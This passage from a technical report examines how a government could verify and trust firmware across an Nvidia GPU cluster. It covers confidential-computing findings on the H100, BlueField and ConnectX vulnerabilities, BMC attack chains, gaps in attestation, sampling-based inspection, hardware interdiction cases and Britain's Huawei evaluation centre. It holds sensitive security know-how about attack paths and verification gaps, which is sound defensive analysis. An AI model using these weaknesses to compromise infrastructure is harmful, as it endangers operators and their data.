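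To measure the mode's effect, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read the 16-megabyte register window at four-byte intervals, about 4.2 million reads. They ran it with the mode off and then on.

| Result of the read | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of fields that returned a value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042, so the firewall clearly works in general. But it returns zero for blocked reads, so a blocked register looks the same as an unused one or one that contains zero. The program also only read the registers, so it did not test which ones an attacker could change.

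Nvidia has not published what most of the registers do. The researchers identified the function of one exposed value, a pointer that moves each time the GPU logs a memory fault, and considered its risk low. They asked Nvidia to explain what the exposed registers do and why the host needs them.

#### What they reported to Nvidia

Gu and colleagues reported all their security findings to Nvidia's product security team. Most of the findings involve information that the system leaves unencrypted in memory shared with the host. For example, the system encrypts the driver's commands to the GSP but not the headers and pointers that organise the queue.

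An attacker on the host first has to find this queue in a large memory. The researchers found this simple to do because the table that lists the queue's pages is at the start of a page, and its first entry is its own address. An attacker can check the start of every 4,096-byte page for a number that matches the page's address. After finding the table, the attacker can follow the driver's activity and might be able to repeat, reorder or skip commands by changing the pointers.

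Wiping the GPU's memory has a similar weakness. SEC2 checks a signature on each wipe command, so an attacker cannot alter the commands. But SEC2 can decrypt and not encrypt, and the signal that the work is complete travels unprotected, so an attacker could tamper with it. The researchers also timed 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GSP. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so someone watching the timing could tell large transfers from small ones.

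None of these findings gives an attacker the model's weights. They suggest, as the researchers also conclude, that Nvidia added encryption to a large older system piece by piece and missed some parts.

#### What they could not determine

The researchers could not determine which processor puts the GPU into confidential mode and produces its attestation reports. In a 2023 Nvidia talk, the FSP does both jobs, but in the patents, SEC2 does them. Gu and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That is reasonable for a customer who trusts Nvidia, but a state trying to inspect the code needs to know which processor's program to examine.

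The researchers also could not establish how CUDA protects users' data and programs on the way to the GPU. They saw which keys the closed software requested, but could only infer from this how it used them. CUDA is the only one of the six data paths in their results table whose confidentiality and integrity they mark as unknown. It also remained unclear how the GSP hands over to SEC2 and why SEC2 cannot encrypt.

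Eight researchers used a suitable machine and an open driver to work out much of how the GPU communicates with the host. They did not read the firmware, and their method could not have revealed a hidden function that stayed inactive during the tests.

Confidential computing is also less useful for large training runs than for a single GPU. Nvidia's first software releases to support it allowed only one GPU per virtual machine. Later releases allow several, but on Hopper, NVLink traffic between GPUs remains unencrypted to preserve speed. Gu and colleagues expected NVLink encryption to arrive with Blackwell.

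### Why network adapters have so much access

A network adapter has to read and write its host's memory to send and receive data. In an AI cluster, adapters typically use remote DMA, in which the adapter in one server reads data directly from memory and the adapter in another server writes it directly into that server's memory. The main processors set up the transfer but do not copy the data. Adapters can also read and write a GPU's memory this way, so the data does not have to pass through the host's memory.

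The IOMMU can confine a network adapter to part of the host's memory, but it cannot block the adapter's access to data it is supposed to send. During training, that data includes the intermediate results that GPUs exchange after each step, so altered firmware could change those results without accessing memory outside the permitted area.

The adapter has access to all the data that passes through it. In a cluster of ordinary eight-GPU servers, this is nearly all the traffic between nodes. In a GB200 rack, the NVLink switches carry most of the data between the 72 GPUs, and the adapters handle traffic to other racks and to storage. Encrypting the data on the host would hide its contents from the adapter but slow the transfers that remote DMA is meant to speed up.

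In 2010, Loïc Duflot and colleagues at ANSSI showed that this access is dangerous. They took control of a Broadcom network card by sending packets to a remote-management function in its firmware, and from there could attack the computer's operating system. A year later they presented a program that ran on the host and looked for abnormal behaviour in the card's processor. It worked because that card let the host examine the processor's state. If a card does not allow this, the host can check little.

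### A second computer in the server

Nvidia's BlueField-3 DPU is much more complex than a simple network card, with its own processors, operating system, BMC and external root of trust (which Nvidia calls the CEC). A reviewer therefore has to examine at least four sets of software on each card: the adapter firmware, the operating system with its boot firmware, the BMC and the CEC. At two cards per compute tray, a 100,000-GPU cluster has 50,000 cards.

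Operators use DPUs to take networking, storage and security work off the host. For example, a cloud provider can run its firewall on the card so that even a customer who controls the whole host cannot turn it off. The same separation also limits the host's owner, because security software on the host cannot list the programs running on the card or inspect its memory. The software can detect the devices that the card presents over PCIe, but some of those exist only as software. BlueField's Virtio-Net function, for instance, creates virtual network cards that the host uses as if they were hardware.

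Administrators manage the card's controllers over the network. NVIDIA's *CEC and BMC Firmware Operations* describes how they send new firmware to the card's BMC through Redfish. Updating the BMC takes about 12 minutes, and updating the CEC takes about 20 seconds. Each controller has two copies of its firmware in flash memory, and the update is written to the inactive copy. After the new version has started successfully, the card also replaces the older copy with it.

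This protects the card well against an interrupted update. It helps less if the new version starts normally but contains a fault or a malicious function, because the card then has no older copy to return to. The administrator also reads the installed version through the card's BMC, so an implant there could report a false version number, as iLOBleed did on HP's servers.

Nvidia's example commands log in as the BMC's root user and turn off the check of the BMC's certificate. An administrator who copies them into a script would send the root password to any machine that answered at the BMC's address. This is a realistic risk on a management network where one compromised BMC can contact the others. An operator can avoid it by installing its own certificates and checking them.

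On some servers, the main BMC can also reset the card's CEC and BMC over a small management bus. Anyone who controls the main BMC can therefore disrupt the card's controllers without logging in to them, but cannot install unsigned firmware through a reset alone.

### BlueField and ConnectX flaws in 2025 and 2026

Nvidia disclosed several flaws in these products between September 2025 and July 2026. In each case below, an attacker who already has some access to the host, a virtual machine or a management interface gains control over the card or its settings.

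| Disclosed | Flaw | Affected part | What the attacker needs | Possible result | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-23256 | BlueField management interface | Local access to that interface | Changed configuration | High |
| October 2025 | CVE-2025-23299 | BlueField and ConnectX management interface | High privileges | Running code | 6.7 |
| July 2026 | CVE-2025-23350 and CVE-2025-23351 | BlueField and ConnectX command interface | A virtual function | Running code on the card | 9.0 |
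| July 2026 | CVE-2026-65094 | BlueField-3 Virtio-Net | A low-privilege account in a virtual machine | Running code | 9.0 |

The September 2025 flaw was in how the management interface controlled access. heise online's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* called it the most dangerous in that group of bulletins but said it was unclear how an attack would work in practice. The same round of updates covered much of Nvidia's networking range. The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Security Updates* (2025) lists ConnectX, several software packages and NVOS, the operating system of the GB200's switch trays.

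*CVE-2025-23299* (2025), a record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, shows that the October flaw requires high privileges, which explains its medium score. That requirement offers limited protection on a server with many administrators.

The two command interface flaws are more serious for a shared cluster. A network card can appear as many separate cards, called virtual functions, so that each virtual machine or container can have its own. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026), someone with access to one virtual function could send a crafted command that makes the card write outside the intended memory, and might then run code on the card. The card also serves the host and the other virtual machines, so this breaks the separation between them. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026) describes the second flaw in identical words, which suggests the same mistake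 in two places.

*CVE-2025-23350*, an explainer from the security company SentinelOne, warns that an attacker could go on to intercept traffic or stay hidden below the operating system. Control of the card gives an attacker a fairly direct way to intercept traffic. Remaining on the card is harder, because code in its memory disappears when the card resets, and firmware written to its flash memory would need a valid signature. But resetting an entire BlueField typically requires power-cycling the whole server, so injected code might survive if the host were reinstalled with only an ordinary restart.

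Nvidia appears to have released unaffected firmware well before it disclosed these two flaws. Lutra Security's record lists general releases before 46.3008 as affected. Nvidia's list of long-term releases includes BlueField-3 firmware 32.47.1026, dated October 2025, and 47 is a later branch than 46. If the numbering works as it seems to, operators could have protected themselves by installing that version more than eight months before the disclosure on 1 July 2026. Those who stayed on older firmware had no public warning that they were missing a critical fix. This is a problem for a state that delays updates to review them, since it cannot always tell from public notices which updates are urgent.

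An attack using the Virtio-Net flaw also starts in a virtual machine. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* (2026) explains that a crafted message lets an attacker choose what to write to memory and where. Nvidia found this flaw itself. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) dates the patches to 28 July.

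None of the public reports describes an attack that used any of these flaws. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026) shows that CISA had not added that flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The lack of reported attacks is only mildly reassuring, because few operators can monitor what runs on a network card.

Patches can also take longer to reach cards that came inside another manufacturer's server. Dell publishes its own advisories for these cards, and in 2026 it issued two for ConnectX flaws that Nvidia had disclosed in 2025. *DSA-2026-121* (2026) covers the October flaw, and *DSA-2026-119* (2026) covers CVE-2025-23262, from the September bulletins. A state that buys complete racks from Nvidia avoids this extra step for its GPU nodes, but probably not for the storage and support servers around them.

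A national cluster's exposure depends on how it divides its machines. If each research team gets entire nodes and no virtual functions, an ordinary user has no obvious way to exploit the three most severe flaws. If teams share nodes through virtual machines or containers with direct access to the network card, one compromised account could be enough to attack the card.

### BlueField-3 in Moore's tests

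The card's BMC offers a different way in, from the management network. Moore included BlueField-3 in a table that compares how far an attacker can get on seven BMC product lines. The table divides an attack into five steps:

1. opening a session without a password
2. raising a low-privilege account to administrator
3. going from administrator to full system rights on the BMC
4. using those rights to change the firmware
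5. going from the firmware to the host

The table in Moore's DEF CON slides combines the last steps differently, with one column for installing firmware as an administrator and another for running code on the host. In both talks, the table separates results Moore demonstrated from weaker ones, such as those that depend on particular conditions. A product's inclusion therefore does not mean an attacker can complete every step on it.

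A BlueField's BMC manages the card itself, which appears in the BMC's Redfish service as a system called "Bluefield". An attacker who went from the BMC to that system would control the card's processors and could interfere with the server's network traffic. To reach the memory of the server's main processors, the attacker would also have to use the card's DMA access and get past any limits set by the IOMMU.

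Because Nvidia builds on OpenBMC, flaws in the shared code are likely to affect BlueField, but runZero's list of affected products does not name it. An owner who searched that list only for the names printed on its hardware could miss 50,000 management controllers. The owner would have to ask Nvidia which OpenBMC fixes each BlueField release contains.

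## Checking that every machine runs the expected firmware

The iLOBleed attackers could fake a firmware update because administrators read the version number from the infected controller itself. A state therefore needs evidence that an infected controller cannot forge. In attestation, a separate protected chip signs a hash of the firmware, and an operator can check a whole cluster this way in a day. Technicians can also read the flash chips with their own equipment, which is far slower but does not rely on the supplier's chips to report correctly.

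Either method can show only that a machine runs the image its supplier published. Whether that image is safe is a separate question.

### Attestation step by step

The Open Compute Project, through which data-centre operators and their suppliers agree on shared designs, sets out the general procedure in Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023). With SPDM, the protocol Nvidia uses, a check has four steps:

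1. The verifier, a program that checks devices for the owner, sends the device a fresh random number, called a nonce. Nvidia's devices take one of 256 bits.
2. The device's root of trust signs hashes of the firmware together with the nonce, using a private key that only it can use.
3. The verifier fetches the device's certificate chain, which links that key to a root certificate the verifier already holds. It checks every signature in the chain and whether the issuer has revoked any of the certificates.
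4. The verifier compares the hashes with a reference manifest, a signed file in which the supplier lists the correct values for a firmware version.

The nonce prevents replay. An attacker who recorded a clean report before installing an implant cannot reuse that report, because it contains an old nonce.

In a GB200 switch tray, the BMC collects signed measurements from the roots of trust over an internal bus, and the verifier retrieves them from the BMC through Redfish, according to NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*. An implant in the BMC could not forge a report without the signing keys, and the verifier would notice if it withheld one. The implant could forward the verifier's challenge to a clean tray and return that tray's answer, but every root of trust has its own key, so a verifier that records which certificate belongs to which tray would catch the substitution.

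However, the switch's command-line tool makes the nonce optional, and the BMC generates one if the operator leaves it out. An implant could then return an old clean report with its old nonce, so operators should always supply their own.

GPUs attest in much the same way. Gu and colleagues found that the GPU supplies two of the five certificates in the H100's chain and the driver on the host supplies the other three. The verifier replaces the driver's copy of the root certificate with its own because an attacker might control the driver. The GPU derives its signing key from a secret burned into the chip and from measurements of its firmware. The GPU's report has 64 records, each with the hash of one piece of firmware or configuration.

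### The owner cannot choose the root

The certificate check in step three depends on whose root certificate the verifier accepts. NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026) states that all of these chips carry certificates rooted in an Nvidia certificate, and that "alternative, non-NVIDIA provided attestation certificates are not supported". BlueField cards have the same restriction. SPDM provides several numbered slots for certificate chains, but according to NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*, the cards support only slot 0, which holds Nvidia's chain. A state can write its own verifier and run every comparison itself, but it must still rely on Nvidia to confirm each device's identity.

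This is a design choice. The Open Compute Project specification lets an owner add its own certificate chain to a device, or replace the manufacturer's, before putting the device into service. The feature is optional. If the owner replaces the manufacturer's chain, it can no longer securely restore the device to its factory state in the field and has to send it back to the manufacturer.

With its own root certificate, a state could reject any device that its staff had not enrolled, even if someone with access to Nvidia's certificate authority had issued a certificate for a counterfeit. Without one, it can get some of this protection by recording every device's certificate on delivery and investigating any new one that appears. That would reveal a device swapped in later, but not a counterfeit in the original shipment. Even with its own root certificate, the state would still have to trust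 the firmware inside each device's root of trust, because that firmware reports the hashes.

A device can generate its own secret, or the manufacturer can generate the secret outside the device and inject it. A manufacturer that injects secrets could keep copies and use them to imitate its customers' devices. The Open Compute Project recommends that devices generate their own secrets and requires manufacturers to report which method they use. Before buying, a state should ask Nvidia which method it uses.

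### Which parts of the rack attest

The table combines Nvidia's lists of attesting devices with the components of a GB200 rack.

| Component | Attests? | What the report covers |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | Yes | Boot firmware, fuses, and firmware the driver loads |
| Switch tray: BMC, FPGA, boot firmware, NVLink switch chips | Yes, through external roots of trust | The firmware image and the root of trust's own firmware |
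| Switch tray: NVOS | Partly, through a TPM (a standard security chip) | The start-up chain and some settings |
| BlueField-3 | Yes, through two roots of trust | Its processors and network adapter; its BMC |
| ConnectX-7 | Yes | Four stages of firmware |
| Compute tray: BMC and HMC | Probably | Each has an external root of trust like those in the switch tray |
| Switch tray: CPLD1 to CPLD4 | Not listed | |
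| Solid-state drives | Not listed | |
| Power shelves and power supplies | Not listed | |

A buyer should test the compute tray's BMC before relying on the "probably".

Nvidia's documents also differ on which parts of the switch tray's software are measured. The general description includes the programs that load NVOS, the tray's operating system, while *TPM Measurements* limits current support to the core boot firmware, drivers and security settings. Neither includes all of NVOS, so an attacker could alter a program inside it without changing the report.

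Each rack has 36 small logic chips in its switch trays, 90 solid-state drives in its compute trays, and 56 devices in its power shelves. That makes 182 devices that are not on Nvidia's lists, or about a quarter of a million in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Some are more dangerous than others. A power supply can shut down a tray but has no access to the model, whereas a drive may store training data and saved copies of the model. The Open Compute Project specification gives drives as an example of devices that can attest, so a large buyer could require drive makers to support attestation.

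### Who makes the comparison

NVIDIA describes itself as both the endorser of its networking products and the provider of their reference values. It publishes many of the manifests through a public service. A wiki page of the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, describes a manifest for the ConnectX-7 network adapter that the service returned in April 2025. The manifest contains a format version and four SHA-512 hashes, one for each stage of the adapter's firmware. It does not include settings that an administrator can change.

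The key that signed this manifest has a 15-year certificate, valid until the end of 2039. If the key leaked, an attacker could sign false reference values until Nvidia revoked the certificate and verifiers picked up the revocation. According to the IETF page, the manifest also does not identify its product in the usual field, so a program has to infer the product from other identifiers. This is a minor obstacle for a state that writes its own verifier.

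Nvidia also offers to do the comparison itself through its Remote Attestation Service, which checks a GPU's evidence in the cloud and returns a signed result. In doing so, Nvidia collects the customer's IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity. A state using the service for a secret project would reveal to Nvidia roughly how many GPUs it had and where they connected from.

Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service, runs these checks daily or on demand through a small program on each host. NVIDIA publishes that program's source code. The service's attestation works on Blackwell and on Vera Rubin, the next generation, but not on Hopper, so an operator with H100s would have to arrange the checks separately. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they can verify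 the identity and location of their GPUs for American export-control audits. If a government rents its cluster from such a company, its machines may therefore report to NVIDIA even if the government doesn't want them to.

The comparison can be done outside Nvidia. Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes software that checks the evidence on the customer's machines but still contacts Nvidia for manifests and revocation status. Intel offers a verification service that can avoid sending GPU evidence to Nvidia, but it also relies on Nvidia for manifests and revocation status. For sites without an internet connection, Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, which stores this data on the premises. Customers need an agreement with Nvidia to get Trust Outpost.

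| Option | Who compares | What still comes from Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Attestation Service | Nvidia | The result itself |
| Local verifier | The owner | Manifests and revocation status, online |
| Intel's service with a local verifier | Intel | Manifests and revocation status, online |
| Trust Outpost | The owner | The software, and stored manifests and revocation data |
| A verifier the state writes | The owner | Manifests, revocation data and the root certificate |

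For a national project, the last option seems best for the network equipment. According to NVIDIA's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)*, the ConnectX manifests also come with the firmware releases, so staff can carry them into an isolated site with the update. Revocation is harder to handle, because an isolated verifier can't recognize a withdrawn certificate until someone brings in a new list.

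The checks will also produce false alarms. Some Hopper GPUs have a repair function that permanently turns off faulty memory channels by altering fuses in the chip. This changes the GPU's measurements, and some older drivers did not recognise the change as legitimate. Nvidia said the resulting attestation failures were not a security problem. If one GPU in a thousand failed for a harmless reason, a daily check of 100,000 GPUs would produce 100 false alarms a day, and the operator might soon stop investigating them.

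### What a matching report proves

A matching report proves that a chip with a key certified by Nvidia signed the expected hashes in response to this challenge. An attacker who rewrote the flash memory of a switch tray's BMC would change its hash, so the report would no longer match. Hiding an implant in the backup copy would fail too, because each of these components has two flash chips for its image and the manifest expects identical contents in both.

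Nvidia goes further and describes attestation as independent confirmation that systems are "operating as intended". A matching hash cannot establish that, because it shows only that the firmware is the official release, whatever that release contains. Nvidia supplies the hardware identity and the reference values, so the confirmation is independent of the machine's operator but not of Nvidia.

The report also leaves out code that an attacker runs only in memory, without writing to flash. The comparison can also miss changes to settings. Moore, for example, used an altered configuration archive to add a program to a BMC. NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* tells verifiers to ignore any measurement without a reference value. NVIDIA has good reason to omit reference values for serial numbers and unused entries, but a state could record the ignored measurements for each machine and investigate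 unexpected changes.

Old firmware is easier to overlook. Gu and colleagues traced the GPU check and found that the verifier reads the firmware version from the report, then fetches the manifest for that version. A genuine but outdated image would therefore match its manifest even if it had known flaws, so the owner has to set a minimum version as a separate rule.

The GPU's report doesn't cover the host's GPU driver either. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a programmer reports that verification still passed after they loaded a modified driver. According to the reply, the check covers the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, but not the driver itself. That firmware includes GSP-RM, the closed program that manages the GPU, so an altered copy of it should produce a mismatch. The host's own security measures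 have to protect the driver.

These checks fail if an attacker compromises the root of trust, because the chip could then sign the expected hashes whatever firmware the device was running. A state can test for this only by examining the machine in some other way.

### Reading the chips directly

To read a flash chip, a technician cuts the power, opens the machine and attaches a clip to the chip's pins, or removes the chip if its pins are out of reach. A small reader copies the contents to a separate computer. The technician then compares the copy with an image prepared from the supplier's package, leaving out the areas that store settings and logs, which differ between machines. A 64-megabyte chip takes at least 27 seconds to read over one data line at 20 megahertz.

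Most of the work is reaching the chip. If one team needed an hour to remove, open, check and return a compute tray, it would need more than twelve working years to check the 25,000 trays in a 100,000-GPU cluster. Each inspection also takes the tray out of service and risks damaging it.

The advantage is that no program on the server takes part in the reading, so an implant like iLOBleed could not hide. But several things remain out of reach:

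- Some code is permanently fixed inside a processor, such as the first program that runs in a GPU's security processor. No external flash chip contains it.
- NVIDIA stores the firmware of its external roots of trust in their internal flash. Reading the BMC's flash chip therefore does not check the program that signs the BMC's attestation report.
- A supplier may encrypt its images. If every machine has the same encrypted file, technicians can still compare copies without understanding them. If each device encrypts with its own key, every chip has different contents and the comparison fails.
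- Someone may have altered the hardware. A tiny device on the line between the flash chip and the controller could change the data as the controller reads it, while the chip itself held a perfect copy.

X-ray images and comparison with a trusted board can reveal an added component. A change inside a chip's silicon is much harder to find, and looking for it usually destroys the chip.

### How many machines to inspect

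Since nobody will open every tray, the state has to choose a random sample. Suppose that k of a cluster's N nodes have altered firmware and that inspectors examine n nodes. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. There are C(N, n) possible samples, and C(N − k, n) of them contain only clean nodes. The chance of finding at least one altered node is therefore:

1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

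For a cluster of 10,000 nodes, this gives:

| Altered nodes | Chance of finding one with 500 inspections | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 40% | about 2,600 |
| 100 | 99.4% | about 295 |

When few nodes are altered, the chance of finding at least one depends mainly on the fraction of the cluster inspected. If inspectors check n of N nodes at random and k are altered, the chance of missing all the altered nodes is roughly (1 − n/N)^k. With ten altered nodes, inspectors need to examine about 26 percent of the cluster for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, or almost 6,500 nodes in a cluster of 25,000.

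These figures assume that an inspection always detects an altered node. If it detects only half of them, 500 inspections have a 22 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten, instead of 40 percent. The choice of nodes also has to be unpredictable, because an attacker who knew the list could remove an implant before the inspection.

Repeated sampling is more likely to find implants that stay in place. With a new random sample of 500 nodes every month, the chance of finding at least one of ten altered nodes reaches 99.8 percent after a year, but only 46 percent if a single node is altered.

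Sampling therefore works well against an attacker who must compromise many machines, for example to shut down most of a cluster at once, but badly against one who needs only a single foothold on the management network. A state should attest every device that supports attestation and use physical inspection mainly to check the roots of trust, because the attestation results are worthless if those fail. Besides the random sample, it makes sense to inspect any machine that fails attestation, comes back from repair or behaves oddly.

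### Tampering in transit

Intelligence services do alter equipment on its way to customers. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA document from June 2010 that Edward Snowden had leaked. It describes how the agency intercepted shipments of servers, routers and other network equipment, took them to a secret location, installed implants, then repackaged the devices and sent them on. A photograph shows people opening a box with the logo of Cisco, the American network equipment maker. The document also describes an implant that made contact only after several months and then gave the agency access to the surrounding network.

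There is no sign that Cisco cooperated. Its chief executive complained to President Obama, and in 2015 the company said it shipped some sensitive orders to addresses unconnected with the customer. This can hide who is buying a router, but it would hardly work for an order of 1,400 AI racks.

Attestation on arrival makes this kind of attack harder than it was in 2010. Intruders would now be more likely to succeed by altering a part that does not attest, or by intercepting spare parts, which may be inspected less carefully than the first delivery. The state can ask the supplier to send a list of device certificates by a separate route, then check each delivered device against it.

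### The disputed Supermicro report

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had added tiny chips to Supermicro server boards at factories in China. According to the magazine, the chips connected to the BMC and gave the attackers a way into the servers, and the operation reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The report relied on 17 unnamed sources.

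Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied Bloomberg's report in unusually specific terms. Apple said it had never found malicious chips in its servers and was under no gag order. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Department of Homeland Security said they had no reason to doubt the companies' statements. In December 2018 Supermicro told customers that an outside investigations firm had tested current and older boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and in 2021 published a longer article, this time with some named sources, describing years of American investigations into Supermicro products. Supermicro rejected that account too.

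The original story is probably wrong, at least in its main details. Nobody has publicly produced one of the altered boards in eight years, although many companies would have had them and had strong reasons to look. Secrecy could explain some of the silence from governments, but it does not explain well why listed companies issued detailed denials, since they could face legal consequences for lying to investors.

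In December 2018 the security researcher Trammell Hudson showed that a small device on a Supermicro board could alter data travelling from the flash chip to the BMC. An attacker inside the factory could more simply write altered firmware straight into the flash chip, which would leave no extra part for an X-ray to find. On a board without a root of trust, this change would probably go unnoticed unless someone read the chip and compared its contents with the expected firmware.

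## Checking that the expected firmware is safe

To learn whether a supplier's published image has a serious flaw or a hidden function, someone has to work out what the program does. If the supplier cooperates, the state's experts can read the source code and check that the shipped program was built from it. Britain spent more than a decade on this approach with equipment from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. If the supplier doesn't cooperate, the experts have to reverse-engineer the machine code. Moore's 2026 research on BMCs, which relied on AI models, is a good test of that approach.

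### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government, which was worried about Huawei equipment in the country's networks. The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary and worked within a budget agreed with Huawei. Because Huawei owned the centre that inspected its equipment, there was a conflict of interest, so the government imposed controls on the centre.

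The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* describes how the British government oversaw the centre. The signals intelligence agency GCHQ directed the appointment of the centre's senior managers, and its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) decided which products mattered for national security. Staff needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services. The Oversight Board, set up in 2014, reported every year to the government's National Security Adviser. The head of the NCSC chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair, and GCHQ had the final say if members disagreed.

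Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence each year and found no major problems, but the centre still depended on Huawei in small ways. Its managing director needed a letter from Huawei to control spending and hiring. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), that letter expired in December 2020 before Huawei issued a new one. In the same year, a contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined.

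HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) counted 38 staff at the end of 2018, and there were 39 at the end of each of the next two years. Recruits worked under escort until they received clearance, which typically took six months. Three who started in 2017 failed the clearance process. Staff could read Huawei's source code and request its hardware. From late 2018 they had a building with room for copies of several operators' networks.

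The NCSC wanted the centre to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years. Staff completed 27 product evaluations in 2017, 39 in 2018, 42 in 2019 and 24 in 2020, when the pandemic kept many of them out of the secure building. Nvidia changed the GB200's tray programs at a rate of about 58 times a year. A centre of this size would have struggled to keep up with that even in its best year, although many of those updates would take less work than a full product evaluation.

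The centre normally reported a flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough, the NCSC could hold back the full details from Huawei while British operators protected themselves, as it did in 2019. Other countries with the same equipment would have had to wait for Huawei's fix.

### Matching the source code to the shipped program

Reviewing source code is useful only if the machines run a program built from that code. Proof of this is called binary equivalence. The usual way to establish it has four steps:

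1. The supplier hands over the complete source code, the build instructions, and the exact compiler and other tools it used.
2. The evaluators build the program on their own clean machines.
3. They set aside the supplier's signature, which they can't reproduce without the private key, and compare the rest with the shipped program.
4. They explain every difference that remains.

The comparison is easy if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code and tools always produce the same program, bit for bit. Many builds are not reproducible, for example because a tool inserts the current time into the program or processes files in a different order on each run.

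HCSEC first tried to establish binary equivalence in 2011 but couldn't, because Huawei's delivery team had sent only the source code for features that British operators had bought (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2020). Huawei did not commit to providing the full code until December 2016. When the new packages arrived, all of them contained more code than before, so the centre had been reviewing incomplete source code for about six years.

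The Strategist's *Huawei*, an Australian commentary, argued that much of the centre's testing might therefore be irrelevant to the products in use. That probably goes too far, because the centre also examined finished programs and real equipment, and most of the flaws in the source code would have been in the products too. But the centre could not rule out that the products contained something that was not in the source code.

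In 2017 the centre and Huawei's engineers tried to make the builds of four products repeatable. After considerable effort they succeeded with one, a piece of broadband equipment. No British operator could install that version because it depended on versions of other software that their networks did not have.

The centre then investigated why the builds kept differing. The virtual machines Huawei used for builds contained leftovers from earlier ones. Some compilers gave different results from the same input, or optimised the code differently depending on the machine's settings. Some components had identical version numbers but significantly different contents. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported that the centre and the NCSC thought it would be better to redesign the whole build process than to keep correcting products one by one.

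By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight builds. The HCSEC Oversight Board called this a "bespoke project", because Huawei was producing matching builds specially for Britain rather than routinely. Huawei promised binary equivalence for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. The public can't easily check whether Huawei kept that promise. City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reports that the government stopped publishing the Board's findings after 2021, and TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the government later closed the Board.

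The NCSC accepted builds that were equivalent but not identical if someone could explain the differences. A state that wants to combine source review with attestation should ask for identical builds. If the hash of its own build matches the supplier's published reference value, attestation can show that every machine runs the code the state's experts read. If the builds differ even slightly, the hashes do not match, and experts have to explain the differences again for each release.

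Huawei also supplied different versions of the same product to different customers. In 2019 the centre had to examine five versions of one 5G base station for four British operators. The NCSC wanted a single version in use worldwide, partly so that Britain could benefit from other countries' analysis. Nvidia's customers seem better placed, since the company publishes one series of packages for each type of rack. Governments that bought the same rack could divide the review. They could also compare the hashes of their packages in minutes, which would reveal a version made for only one of them.

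### Why Britain's assurance stayed limited

The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018 and significantly more in 2019. These problems included default passwords and memory errors in programs that anyone on the public network could reach.

Its study of a 4G base station found that one version of the software contained 70 full copies of the encryption library OpenSSL, from four OpenSSL releases, and 304 partial copies. Huawei cut the full copies to six in a later version, but that version still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some of them from 2006. When a security fix for OpenSSL comes out, a supplier with hundreds of scattered copies is likely to miss some.

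Huawei's coding rules required programmers to copy data with safe functions, which check that the data fits. On one circuit board exposed to untrusted networks, about 11 percent of the direct calls to one common kind of copying function still used unsafe versions. Some source files also redefined the name of a safe function so that calls to it ran the unsafe one. A reviewer who searched the code for the forbidden names would have missed these calls. The NCSC thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of correcting it.

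In 2018 the HCSEC Oversight Board told the National Security Adviser that it could give only limited assurance that Britain had dealt with the risks from Huawei's equipment. Reviewers could not trace the source code they had examined to the programs in use, and support for important third-party software would end before the products containing it reached the end of their lives. In 2019 the Board added that Huawei's engineering had serious and systematic defects and that the company had no credible plan to correct them, despite its promise to spend $2 billion on the problem over five years. The Board could give even limited assurance only because HCSEC knew the defects in the installed equipment well, and it expected new products to be harder to manage.

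Removing a problem also took much longer than finding it. Many circuit boards ran an old operating system in which all programs shared the same memory, so a flaw in any program exposed the others. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 percent of the affected boards. A year later, a quarter still needed to be updated or replaced.

American sanctions made the centre's work harder. In 2019 the United States put Huawei, and with it the centre, on a trade blacklist, which delayed the delivery of testing tools. Huawei began replacing American components, so the centre had to spend more time examining hardware. The NCSC and Huawei moved the centre into a separate company to escape the blacklist. In July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products because it feared it could no longer provide enough assurance about them. A state that set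 up a similar centre for American firmware would also be exposed to changes in American trade rules.

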